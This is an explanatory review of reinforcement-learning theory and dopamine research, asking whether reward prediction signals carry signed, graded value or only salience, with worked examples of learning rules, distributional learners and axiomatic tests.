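# Do reinforcement-learning reward signals encode graded value or only salience?

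## Reward, value, surprise and salience: what is being asked

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from the consequences of actions. The term refers both to a branch of artificial intelligence, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to maximise a numerical reward, and to a family of theories about how animals and people learn. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), has chapters on psychology and neuroscience as well as algorithms.

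In both animals and programs, a signal follows each outcome and changes what the learner does next time. The best-studied such signal in animals is dopamine, a chemical messenger. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) puts the number of dopamine neurons in the human brain at about 400,000, most of them in two small clusters in the midbrain, with fibres that reach widely through the brain. Neuroscientists disagree about whether these neurons encode how much better or worse an outcome was than the learner expected, or only that something notable has happened, good or bad. The designer of an artificial learner writes the reward and knows what it contains, so the practical question is how much training depends on the size of the reward.

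### Reward, value and policy

A woman starts a new job and buys her lunch nearby. Her enjoyment of each lunch is the reward. After a few weeks she has learned roughly how much reward to expect from each café, and that expectation is the café's value to her. Value also includes rewards that come later. A loyalty card with nine of its ten stamps has value because it will lead to a free lunch, even though it gives her nothing to eat today. Her policy is the rule she uses to choose in each situation, such as going to the noodle bar on most days and the bakery when it rains. The prediction error is the reward she received minus the reward she expected. If she scores her lunches out of ten, a 7 gives an error of +2 at a café where she expects a 5, and −2 at a café where she expects a 9.

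The standard laboratory example comes from Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. A small light comes on, a monkey touches a lever, and it receives a drop of fruit juice, which is the reward. At first the light means nothing to the monkey. After several days of training, the monkey reaches for the lever as soon as the light appears, which is evidence that the light now has value. The policy is "when the light comes on, reach". Schultz and colleagues add that the worth of a reward varies with the animal's internal state and past experience, so the volume of juice is only a proxy for what the signal is supposed to track.

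### The two formulas

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how an expectation changes with experience. In its simplest form it reads:

V becomes V + αδ, where δ = r − V

The value of a cue, V, is the reward the learner currently expects when the cue appears. The reward it receives is r. The signed prediction error, δ (delta), is r minus V, so it is positive when the outcome beats the expectation and negative when it falls short. The learning rate, α (alpha), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the fraction of the error added to V. In an example from Diederen and Fletcher, someone expects £10 and receives £16, so the error is £6, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the next expectation is £13.

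When several cues appear together, V is the sum of their separate values, which explains blocking. A rat learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows every time. The rat still expects food after the light but learns nothing about the sound. Because the light already fully predicts the food, δ is zero and the sound's value does not change. Pairing a noticeable cue with a reward is therefore not enough for learning. Blocking does not show whether the error has a sign, because the error here is zero.

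In an example used in the rest of this section, a green light always precedes 1 unit of juice and a blue light always precedes 4 units. The learning rate is 0.1 and both values start at 0. On the first trial the errors are 1 and 4, so the values rise to 0.1 and 0.4. On the second trial the errors are 0.9 and 3.6, and the values rise to 0.19 and 0.76. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n trials V = r(1 − 0.9ⁿ), where r is the amount of juice. After ten trials the green light has a value of about 0.65 and the blue light about 2.61.

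Now the experimenter shows the green light and withholds the juice. The signed prediction error is 0 − 0.65 = −0.65, and the unsigned prediction error, which is its absolute value, is +0.65. If the experimenter had delivered 1.3 units instead of the usual 1, both errors would have been +0.65. The unsigned error is therefore the same whether the reward is larger or smaller than predicted by a given amount.

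Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats each trial as a single lump. It has no place for the moments within a trial, and it cannot explain how a cue that already predicts food can itself train the animal to respond to a still earlier cue. In many tasks the delay is the whole difficulty. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may discover the mistake only many steps later, at a dead end. Temporal-difference (TD) learning deals with this by computing an error at every moment:

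δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward at this step, V(now) is the total future reward the learner expected from its present situation, and V(next) is the total it expects from the situation it has just entered. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 units three steps away is worth 7.29 now. If the expectations are accurate, V(now) equals, on average, r plus the discounted value of V(next). The TD error is the difference between the two. A learner can compute it one step later, without waiting for the end of the trial.

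Suppose that training is complete, the light predicts 1 unit of juice one step later, and γ is 1. The animal cannot predict the light, so the value just before it is 0. When the light comes on, no juice has arrived yet but the value rises to 1, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = +1. When the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 at the time it was due. The positive error has moved from the reward to the earliest event that predicts it, whereas a signal that only recorded the arrival of juice would still occur when the juice arrived.

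### Four kinds of salience

Salience is an event's power to draw attention. The word covers several properties, and the claim that "dopamine signals salience" means something different for each.

Physical salience comes from intensity or conspicuousness alone, as with a loud bang or a bright flash. Novelty salience comes from not having met the thing before, and it wears off with repetition. An event has surprise salience when it is unexpected at that moment, even if it is familiar. For example, a church bell heard every day for years is surprising at three in the morning. Anything that affects the learner's welfare, for better or worse, has motivational salience, so the smell of food and the sight of a wasp both have it.

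Diederen and Fletcher discuss these four separately and suggest that they may reflect how far the brain has processed a stimulus. Intensity is available almost at once, while surprise requires the brain to have identified the event and compared it with a prediction. Other papers group these properties differently. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, lists three forms of salience and counts novelty and surprise as one, whereas *Novelty or Surprise?* (2013) argues that merging the two is a confusion and gives an important example from the dopamine literature. *Early Salience Signals Predict Interindividual Asymmetry in Decision Accuracy* (2024) defines salience broadly to include sensory intensity, novelty, surprise and relevance to the learner's goals. A finding about one of these properties does not necessarily apply to another.

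Surprise salience is the kind most closely tied to the formulas, because one common measure of it is the unsigned prediction error. In many theories, the signed error determines whether an expectation should go up or down, and the unsigned error determines how fast it should change, because a learner whose predictions keep failing should give new evidence more weight.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues use "incentive salience" for the pull that a reward, or a cue for a reward, exerts on behaviour, such as the urge to cross the street after smelling fresh bread. They also call this "wanting". The pull depends on value and applies only to rewards, so Schultz distinguishes it from the attention that an event draws whether it is good or bad. The claim that dopamine encodes incentive salience is therefore closer to the claim that it encodes value than the word "salience" suggests.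 Incentive salience also differs from a teaching signal. As Diederen and Fletcher summarise the argument, blocking dopamine stops animals from seeking rewards but leaves their valuation of the outcome, and the associated prediction error, intact. They find this hard to reconcile with the evidence for prediction errors in dopamine, and note that many researchers now give dopamine both roles.

### Three questions in one

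The question of whether a reward signal encodes graded value or only salience combines three questions: whether the signal has a sign, so that good and bad outcomes push it in opposite directions; whether it grows with the amount of reward; and whether it depends on what the learner expected. A signal can have any combination of these properties.

The two lights from the earlier example show that the questions can have different answers. Each row below describes a possible eleventh trial, after ten trials of ordinary training.

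| What happens | Reward received | Signed prediction error | Unsigned prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, then the usual 1 unit | 1 | +0.35 | 0.35 |
| Green light, then nothing | 0 | −0.65 | 0.65 |
| Green light, then 1.3 units | 1.3 | +0.65 | 0.65 |
| Blue light, then the usual 4 units | 4 | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| Blue light, then 1 unit | 1 | −1.61 | 1.61 |

A neuron that tracked only the amount of juice would respond equally to 1 unit after the green light and 1 unit after the blue one. A signed prediction error is slightly positive in the first case and strongly negative in the second. An unsigned error also differs between the two cases, but it is larger in the second. A signal with only two levels, "better than expected" and "worse than expected", would have a sign and depend on expectation, but it would respond equally to bonuses of 0.35 and 1.39 units.

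Salience can be graded, just as value can, so a graded response is not necessarily a value signal. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010) points out that behavioural reactions to salient stimuli grow with physical intensity, or with the value of the associated reward or punishment, depending on the kind of salience. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes a neural example, an early part of the dopamine response that increases with a stimulus's physical impact, whatever its reward or aversive value.

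In the most obvious experiment, a researcher gives an animal unexpected drops of juice of different sizes and finds that bigger drops produce bigger responses. The signed prediction error grows with the size of the drop, but so does the unsigned error, because the animal wasn't expecting juice. Motivational salience also grows, since a large drop matters more to the animal than a small one. Physical salience may grow as well, because a larger drop flows for longer and wets more of the mouth. The result therefore rules out very little beyond a signal that only detects that an event occurred.

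To tell the remaining candidates apart, an experimenter has to vary them independently. Omitting an expected reward, or giving less than the animal expected, tests whether the signal is signed. Comparing a reward with an equally important punishment separates value from motivational salience. Keeping the reward constant while changing the prediction tests whether the signal depends on expectation, and using equally bright cues that promise different amounts controls for physical intensity. Few experiments do all of this at once, which is a large part of why researchers can disagree about similar recordings.

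The two answers can both be true. Diederen and Fletcher observe that any prediction error is a salient event, so a neuron that encodes signed errors will often be active when something notable happens. From their reading of the literature, they see little doubt that dopamine encodes reward prediction errors, but they consider it an open question whether it also encodes anything else.

### From 1972 to 1997, and the dispute since

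Rescorla and Wagner's model explained blocking with prediction error, but it soon had competitors. Nicholas Mackintosh in 1975, and John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall in 1980, proposed theories of learning centred on changes in the attention a cue receives. Both sides of the present dispute therefore come from the psychology of conditioning, well before anyone tied either to dopamine.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought temporal-difference (TD) methods into the psychological and biological literature in the early 1980s. Schultz and colleagues note that the algorithm was inspired by behavioural data on how animals learn predictions. TD learning therefore resembles animal behaviour partly by design, but it was not designed to resemble the firing of particular neurons. Engineers also used it, most famously in a program that learned backgammon in 1992. Popular accounts often leave out the behavioural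 origin and describe TD learning as an engineering method that neuroscientists later found in the brain.

Montague et al. (1996) set out the theory for dopamine and used it to predict how people choose in a simple card game. The 1997 review in *Science* compared the TD error with recordings from monkeys. The neurons fired in response to unexpected juice. After training, they fired in response to a light that predicted the juice instead, and their firing fell below its resting rate when expected juice failed to arrive. Because firing rates cannot be negative, the model treats a neuron's output as a baseline rate plus the TD error, so a pause in firing represents a negative error.

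This was strong evidence on two of the three questions, sign and expectation, but weaker evidence on amount. Schultz and colleagues compared the neurons with a simulation that used a fixed quantity of reward, and a match in timing and direction does not establish how the response scales. They also reported that new stimuli that made the animals turn and look activated the neurons, usually for only a few presentations. This activity fits the model less well. *Novelty or Surprise?* calls such responses an important problem for the prediction-error account, because sudden sights and sounds produce them even when the stimulus has never been paired with reward.

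The argument has reopened mainly because experiments have become more complex. *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, traces the change. The classic studies used highly trained animals on simple tasks. In 2019, Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published recordings from mice in a virtual maze. They found dopamine neurons that responded to visual cues, movement or cognitive demands, a variety that the classic model could not explain.

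In some of the rival accounts that followed, the dopamine signal has no positive or negative sign. Erin Calipari and her colleagues reported in 2022 that dopamine release follows foot shocks as well as pleasant events and is highest for new stimuli. Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington propose that dopamine sets the rate of learning. Vijay Namboodiri objects to how the original TD model treats time. It has to keep a running clock after every cue that might predict a reward, which he considers impossible for an animal. In his alternative, dopamine marks an event as meaningful enough for the animal to look back for its cause. He and his colleagues reported that this model predicted dopamine release better than the TD model in 11 experiments.

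Defenders of prediction errors have responded by revising the model. In Daw and Witten's newer version, each neuron receives only a narrow selection of the brain's inputs, so single cells look specialised while the population as a whole carries a full prediction error. Joe Paton told The Transmitter that his group had rerun Namboodiri's tests and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models, though the work was not yet published. Namboodiri called the point fair but replied that a theory that needs a different version for each experiment has its own problem. His objection has some force, because "prediction error" now names a family of models, some of which can fit results that would have counted against the 1997 version.

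## What a learner ends up valuing under each kind of teaching signal

Suppose a learner can choose between three options. Option A always gives 1 unit of reward. Option B gives 10 units with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Option C takes away 10 units with probability 0.2 and otherwise has no effect. The average rewards are 1, 2 and −2, so a learner trained to maximize total reward over many choices should prefer B, then A, then C.

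The learner starts without knowing these averages. After each outcome of choosing an option, it adjusts the value it assigns to that option. If the value settles, it does so where the upward and downward steps cancel out on average. Where that happens depends on which signal drives the steps.

### The signed error leads to the mean

Under Rescorla and Wagner's rule, each step is α(r − V). For option B, the average step is

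α[0.2 × (10 − V) + 0.8 × (0 − V)] = α(2 − V)

The average error is positive when V is below 2 and negative when V is above 2, so V moves towards 2 from either side. At V = 2, one outcome in five produces an error of +8 and the other four produce errors of −2, which cancel. For any option, the average error is the mean reward minus V, so the values of A and C settle at their mean rewards, 1 and −2.

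With a fixed learning rate, the value of B keeps fluctuating. If α is 0.1 and the value is 2, a win raises it to 2.8 and a blank lowers it to 1.8. Reducing the learning rate over time removes this jitter. The learned value depends on the size of the prize throughout. If B's prize were 20 units instead of 10, its value would settle at 4.

### The sign alone leads to the median

Now suppose that the signal has only two levels. The learner raises V by α when the outcome is better than expected, lowers it by α when the outcome is worse, and leaves it alone when the two are equal. The average step is

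α[P(r > V) − P(r < V)]

where P means "the probability that". The steps cancel when outcomes are as likely to exceed V as to fall short of it, which is the definition of the median.

For option B, at any V between 0 and 10, the outcome beats V a fifth of the time and falls short four-fifths of the time. The value drops by 0.6α per trial on average until it reaches 0. An occasional win then lifts it by one step, and the next trial without a prize brings it back. For option C, the value climbs to 0 from below in the same way. The learner ends up valuing A at 1 and both B and C at 0. It will choose A every time, earning half of what B would have paid on average, and it has no preference between B's occasional prize and C's occasional loss. B's value would still settle at 0 if its prize were 10,000 units.

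Losing information about size does little harm when rewards are spread symmetrically around their average, because the mean and the median then coincide. It can even help, since a single extreme outcome cannot move the value by more than α. It causes problems when some outcomes are rare and large, and in tasks that the learner either passes or fails. If passing pays 1 and failing pays 0, a method that works 60% of the time and one that works 90% of the time both have a median of 1.

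### The unsigned error has no stable resting point

If the learner used surprise itself as the update, the rule would be

V becomes V + α|r − V|

A step is never negative, so V can only rise or stay the same. For option A, V climbs to 1 and stops there if it starts below 1, but keeps rising if it starts above 1. The outcomes of options B and C vary, so at least one of them always differs from V, and V keeps rising.

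Option C, the parking space, shows how large the error can become. If V starts at 0 and α is 0.1, the first fine is a surprise of 10 units and raises C's value to 1. An uneventful visit is then a surprise of 1 unit and raises the value to 1.1. After 50 trials, C has an average value of about 233.

| Option | Mean reward | Median reward | Average unsigned error when V equals the mean | Average V after ten updates by the unsigned error |
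|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.64 |
| C | −2 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.19 |

After ten trials, the most harmful option has the highest learned value. Starting the learner at the true means would not fix this, because B and C would then each produce a surprise of 8 units a fifth of the time and 2 units otherwise. Any quantity computed from those surprises alone would be the same for both options.

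### What surprise is useful for

The leading theories of learning use surprise only to set the learning rate. In Pearce and Hall's theory, a cue whose consequences have recently been surprising deserves more attention. Diederen and Fletcher give a version that combines this idea with Rescorla and Wagner's signed error. The learning rate on trial n is

αₙ = η|δₙ₋₁| + (1 − η)αₙ₋₁

where δₙ₋₁ is the error on the previous trial and η (eta), between 0 and 1, sets how much that error counts against the older learning rate. The value then changes by αₙδₙ.

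In the run below, η and the first learning rate are both 0.5. A cue predicts 1 unit of reward for five trials, and then the reward stops.

| Trial | Reward | Value before | Signed error | Learning rate | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | +0.13 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.97 | +0.03 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
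| 6 | 0 | 0.98 | −0.98 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.86 | −0.86 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.39 | −0.39 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

By the sixth trial the learning rate has fallen, so the first missing reward lowers the learned value by only 0.12. That surprise raises the next learning rate to 0.55, and the second missing reward lowers the value by 0.47. Because its rate changes, this learner can ignore some noise and still react fairly quickly to real changes, whereas a learner with a fixed rate can only improve at one by getting worse at the other.

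Because of the one-trial delay, the learner fixes αₙ before it sees the outcome, so the average step still points towards the mean reward. If an outcome's surprise also scaled the step for that same outcome, the step would grow with the square of the error, and large errors would get extra weight. For option B, the upward and downward steps would then cancel where 0.2 × (10 − V)² = 0.8 × V², which gives V = 3.33 instead of the mean reward of 2.

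Mackintosh's theory adjusts attention in nearly the opposite direction from Pearce and Hall's. Attention to a cue, and with it the cue's learning rate, rises when the cue predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and falls otherwise. For cue X, the learning rate rises if |r − V(X)| is smaller than |r − V(others)|. Suppose a light always comes before food, while a buzzer sounds at random. Once an animal has learned about the light, Pearce and Hall's rule reduces attention to it because there is nothing left to learn, while Mackintosh's rule increases attention to it because it predicts food better than the buzzer does. A person choosing between weather forecasters faces a similar conflict, since it makes sense to listen to the one who is usually right but also to study the one whose record is still unclear.

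Both theories need the size of the error without its sign, so a brain signal that tracks surprise would fit either. Both also need another signal that separates good outcomes from bad ones. But some learning doesn't involve good or bad outcomes, such as learning that a bell follows a flash when neither leads to reward. Diederen and Fletcher point out that standard reward-learning models can't learn this, because they update only when an outcome is better or worse than expected. An error about which event comes next could drive this kind of learning.

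### Training a policy directly

The learners so far estimate values and then choose between them. Many artificial learners adjust their policy directly instead, by a method called the policy gradient. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the program changes the adjustable numbers in its policy, θ (theta), by

Δθ = α(r − b) ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely. The baseline, b, is a reference level of reward, and r − b is the advantage. The program makes the action more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

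For the three options, the simplest policy keeps one preference score per option and chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. The average change in the score of option i then works out as

α × p(i) × (mean reward of option i − mean reward of the whole policy)

where p(i) is the probability of choosing option i. If the policy chooses each option a third of the time, it earns 1/3 of a unit on average. With α = 1, the score of A rises by 0.22 on average and that of B by 0.56, while that of C falls by 0.78.

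The baseline cancels out of this expression. Adding 100 to every reward would also leave the average update unchanged, because the mean reward of each option and of the whole policy would rise by the same amount. Intuitively, probabilities must sum to 1, so equal bonuses for every action cancel. Individual updates do change, however. With 100 added and no baseline, a learner that picks C and incurs the fine still receives 90, and strongly reinforces C. These errors average out only over many trials, so designers subtract a baseline to reduce the noise.

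This result applies to a single choice, or to tasks that always have the same number of steps. If the program can influence how long the task lasts, a positive constant added at every step rewards it for stalling.

Multiplying every reward by 3 triples the average update, just as tripling α would. Any positive multiplier leaves the update's direction unchanged. Rewards are therefore like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the zero point and the size of a degree are conventions but the ratio of two differences is not. In the example, A is better than C by three times as much as B is better than A, and the policy gradient depends on that ratio.

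Keeping only the sign of r − b discards how far the reward r is from the baseline b. The learner receives +1 for beating the baseline, −1 for falling short and 0 for a tie. The average signal for an option is therefore the probability of beating b minus the probability of falling short of it, and training increases that quantity. The baseline no longer cancels out when options are compared, so the option the learner comes to favor depends on b.

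| Fixed baseline | Signal for A | Signal for B | Signal for C | Option that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +1 | +1 | +0.6 | A and B equally |
| 0.5 | +1 | −0.6 | −1 | A |
| 5 | −1 | −0.6 | −1 | B |

The program learns to take the safe unit when the baseline is 0.5, but it learns to gamble when the baseline is 5, because then only a raffle win counts as success. It would gamble even if losing tickets carried a penalty of 1,000 units, because a bad loss and a mild one both count as −1.

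For a binary reward, taking the sign here doesn't change the direction of the average update. If rewards are 0 and 1 and the baseline lies between them, the sign of r − b equals 2r − 1, which is the original reward doubled and shifted by a constant. The value learner in the pass-or-fail example lost information from the same kind of reward because its reference point moved with its own estimate until it reached the median. Some training methods for language models also use a moving reference, the average reward over a group of attempts at the same task. The section on training experiments covers its effects.

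### Many learners with different biases

A group of learners that use only signs can distinguish B from C, although a single one cannot. Each learner has its own bias, τ (tau), between 0 and 1. It raises its estimate by ατ when an outcome equals or exceeds the estimate, and lowers it by α(1 − τ) when the outcome falls below. A learner with τ = 0.9 takes upward steps nine times as large as its downward steps, so its estimate settles near the 90th percentile, where about nine outcomes in ten fall below it. A learner with τ = 0.5 settles at the median.

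With five learners whose biases are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the most optimistic learner settles at 10 on option B and the other four at 0, for an average of 2. On option C, the most pessimistic learner settles at −10 and the other four at 0, for an average of −2. On option A, all five settle at 1. The averages match the true means, and the disagreement between the learners shows how risky each option is. Learning the spread of rewards as well as their mean is called distributional reinforcement learning.

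*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) studies the version of this method for tasks with many steps. Each learner computes TD errors but uses only their sign. The paper proves that the estimates converge under weaker assumptions about the rewards than the usual proofs for ordinary TD learning need, because no single outcome can cause a huge step. The estimates may converge to a region instead of a point. If an option gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, every number in between is a median, and the estimate of the learner with τ = 0.5 can drift within that range.

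The number of learners matters. With only two, at biases of 0.25 and 0.75, both settle at 0 on option B and the group misses the prize entirely. With three evenly spaced learners, the average is 3.33. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, give a limit on this error. When all rewards lie between a minimum and a maximum, the group's average differs from the true value by at most

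(maximum − minimum) / (2m(1 − γ)²)

where m is the number of learners and γ is the discount factor. Doubling the number of learners halves the limit. A γ close to 1 raises it steeply, because small errors build up from step to step.

They also compared a group of 128 sign-only learners with ordinary TD learning on nine small simulated tasks, measuring how accurately each method estimated the mean after 1,000 updates. The group did better where rewards were occasionally very large and where rewards were fixed but the next situation was random. Ordinary TD learning did far better in the task with no randomness. Discarding the size of each error can therefore improve an estimate of average reward, which is surprising if one expects a graded value to need a graded signal. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have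 a limited understanding of how much these estimates vary from sample to sample.

A group of learners can also keep the sizes of its errors but weight good and bad surprises differently. On option B, a learner that gives good surprises four times the weight of bad ones settles at 5. At that value, wins produce an error of +5 a fifth of the time and blanks produce −5 four-fifths of the time, so the fourfold weight balances them. A learner with the opposite bias settles at 0.59, and one with equal weights settles at the mean, 2. These values are called expectiles. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) explains that expectiles generalise the mean as percentiles generalise the median.

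Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2020) proposed that dopamine neurons form such a group. The theory's distinctive prediction is that optimistic and pessimistic neurons can respond in opposite directions to the same reward. If option B unexpectedly gave 3 units, for example, the reward would be smaller than the optimistic learner predicted and larger than the pessimistic one predicted. The next section covers the recordings that tested this in mice, and *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in monkeys' brains.

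Expectiles are harder to learn when rewards come after several steps, because the learner has to update from its expectations about the next situation. The obvious method, treating the group's estimates as a sample of possible outcomes, understates how much the outcomes vary. For option B, the possible outcomes are 0 and 10, but the three estimates above run only from 0.59 to 5. Repeating the method at every step narrows the spread further, and Rowland and colleagues found that it soon collapsed to a single point. They fixed this by working out a set of outcomes consistent with the estimates and learning from those. If the brain uses expectiles over long delays, it presumably needs to do something equivalent.

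The cells that receive dopamine, and not only the neurons that release it, can give good and bad surprises different weights. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* simulates two sets of cells in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of its dopamine. In one version, both sets receive the same TD error but use different learning rates for its positive and negative values.

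The sign-only groups show why an all-or-nothing response in a dopamine neuron would not prove that the brain ignores the size of rewards. Many such neurons with different thresholds could represent size together. If every neuron sent the same two-level signal, though, the learner would again have only a single estimate.

### A formal test for reward prediction errors

All these calculations assume the reward is a known number. In an animal or a person, the amount of juice or money is only a proxy for reward, and the experimenter cannot see what the subject expected. Researchers usually assume that reward rises in proportion to the juice or money, simulate the expectations with a learning model, and check whether brain activity correlates with the resulting prediction errors.

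The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* (2008), see several problems with this correlation method. If the correlation is poor, the assumptions about reward or learning may be wrong, rather than the idea of a prediction error. If it is good, a supporter of salience can propose a new definition of salience that fits equally well. The method may also lack the power to distinguish the candidates. When Caplin and Dean simulated one published experiment, the prediction errors from two different learning models and the reward itself changed in almost the same way from trial to trial.

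Their alternative comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson asked what pattern of choices would show that a person was maximising utility, given that nobody can observe utility directly. Caplin and Dean ask what pattern a brain signal must follow if there is any definition of reward and expectation at all under which it reports the difference between the two. In their set-up, a subject holds a lottery with known odds and then learns which prize it has produced. Write D(z, p) for the strength of the signal when prize z comes from lottery p. The signal must obey three axioms:

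- **Coherent prize dominance.** If D(z, p) > D(z′, p), then D(z, p′) > D(z′, p′). A prize that produces a stronger signal than another prize in one lottery must do so in every lottery that offers both.
- **Coherent lottery dominance.** If D(z, p) > D(z, p′), then D(z′, p) > D(z′, p′). If a prize produces a stronger signal when it comes from one lottery than from another, the same must hold for every other prize that both lotteries offer.
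- **No surprise equivalence.** D(z, certain z) = D(z′, certain z′). All fully expected prizes must produce the same signal, however good or bad they are.

The table applies four candidate signals to lotteries over 10 units and nothing. It assumes that the subject expects the average payoff.

| Prize and lottery | Signed error | Unsigned error | Reward itself | Sign only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, when its chance was 0.2 | +8 | 8 | 10 | +1 |
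| 0, when the chance of 10 was 0.2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 10, when its chance was 0.8 | +2 | 2 | 10 | +1 |
| 0, when the chance of 10 was 0.8 | −8 | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| 10, for certain | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0, for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The signed error satisfies all three axioms. The unsigned error satisfies no-surprise equivalence but violates both dominance axioms, because it is larger for a win than for a blank when wins are rare but smaller when wins are common. The reward itself violates no-surprise equivalence, because a guaranteed reward of 10 produces a stronger signal than a guaranteed reward of 0.

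If a signal fails the axioms, that rules out every possible definition of reward and expectation, not just one model, and shows which part of the idea is wrong. Passing is weaker evidence because a signal that never changes also passes, so an experimenter must first show that the signal responds to prizes. The axioms are necessary but in general not sufficient, although they are sufficient when there are only two prizes. Caplin and Dean's *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* (2007) adds two continuity conditions that make them sufficient for larger sets.

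Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012), in *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, turn the axioms into a pattern that is easy to look for. Suppose people can win or lose £1, and the signal is plotted against the probability of the outcome that occurred. If they expect the average payoff, wins with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have signed errors of +1.5, +1, +0.5 and 0, and losses with the same probabilities have errors of −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0. The two lines slope in opposite directions and meet when the outcome is certain. For an unsigned error, the lines would coincide. Talmi and colleagues stress that the signal must vary with probability for wins and for losses separately, not just in the difference between them.

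The axioms test whether a signal has a sign and depends on expectation, but they test much less strictly whether it reflects amount. The sign-only signal in the table also satisfies them, because the formal statements apply only when one signal is strictly stronger than another, and here the signal is equally strong at both odds. An experiment with two prizes therefore cannot rule out an all-or-nothing signal by these axioms alone, though Talmi and colleagues' stricter pattern would. Adding a third prize would also rule it out. Suppose the prizes are 0, 1 and 10. In a lottery worth 2 on average, 0 and 1 both produce −1. In a lottery worth 0.5 on average, 1 produces +1 and 0 still produces −1. The prize of 1 produces a stronger signal than the prize of 0 in one lottery and an equal signal in the other, which violates coherent prize dominance.

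Even with many prizes, the basic test concerns only order. Caplin and Dean show that if one scale of reward fits the signal, so does any other that ranks the lotteries the same way. A response twice as strong therefore does not imply a prediction error twice as large. To measure differences in reward with the signal, a researcher needs the stronger condition that the signal's strength depends only on experienced reward minus predicted reward. Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) applied the basic test to brain scans in *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*. The section on human brain signals describes their results.

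## Single-neuron recordings: does dopamine firing scale with reward?

To record from a single neuron, a researcher lowers a fine electrode into the brain of an awake animal until it picks up the electrical impulses of one cell. The animal performs a task hundreds of times while a computer logs each impulse. The researcher then calculates the cell's firing rate in a short window after an event, such as a drop of juice, and compares it with the resting rate. This method can separate the response to a cue from the response to a reward two seconds later. It can show that firing correlates with an event, but it can't show what effects the firing has.

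Dopamine neurons fire only a few impulses in response to a reward. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, Bayer and Glimcher (2005) recorded monkey dopamine neurons that fired about 5 times a second at rest and 26 times a second just after an unexpected reward. Over the 150 milliseconds in which they measured the response, that is about 0.8 impulses at rest and 4 in a burst. A burst can therefore add about three impulses, while a pause can remove less than one. Researchers therefore average over many trials, and they can measure increases in firing much more easily than decreases.

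Researchers also have to decide which cells release dopamine. In monkeys, they usually identify them by their long impulses and slow resting rate. Bayer and Glimcher also required a burst after an unexpected reward, so every neuron in their sample responded to reward by design. Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005), in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, kept every cell with the right electrical properties, whether or not it responded, so their figures are a better guide to how common a response is.

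### Timing and expectation

Schultz and colleagues estimated in 1997 that 55 to 80% of monkeys' dopamine neurons show the responses described in the first section. They didn't give the total number of cells, and their well-known figure shows one neuron. When the juice was missing, that neuron paused more than a second after the light. Nothing in between could have triggered the pause, so the brain must keep track of when the juice is due. The neurons fired in response to juice that came half a second early or late, but they paused at the usual time only if it was late.

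Later experiments changed what the animal could expect without changing the reward. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes one in which monkeys always received a reward after an unpredictable wait. As the wait grew longer, the reward became more likely to come at the next moment, and the neurons responded less when it came. Mice showed the same pattern, but it reversed when the reward came on only 90% of trials. In that case, a long wait suggested that no reward was coming, and the neurons responded more to a late reward. A simple tally of recent rewards would not produce this reversal.

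Researchers have also repeated the blocking experiment while recording from dopamine neurons. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that the neurons did not pause when no reward followed the blocked cue, but fired when one did. In a related test, monkeys learned that a particular stimulus cancelled the reward that another cue normally predicted. The missing reward then caused no pause, while an unexpected reward caused a strong burst. Whether a missing reward causes a pause therefore depends on what the animal has learned to expect.

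### Amount and probability

Tobler and colleagues gave monkeys unannounced drops of 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 ml of juice. Of 55 neurons, 43 fired significantly more after the largest drop than after the smallest. The largest drop raised firing by a median of 159%. As discussed in the first section, this experiment is ambiguous because surprise and several kinds of salience also grow with the size of an unexpected drop.

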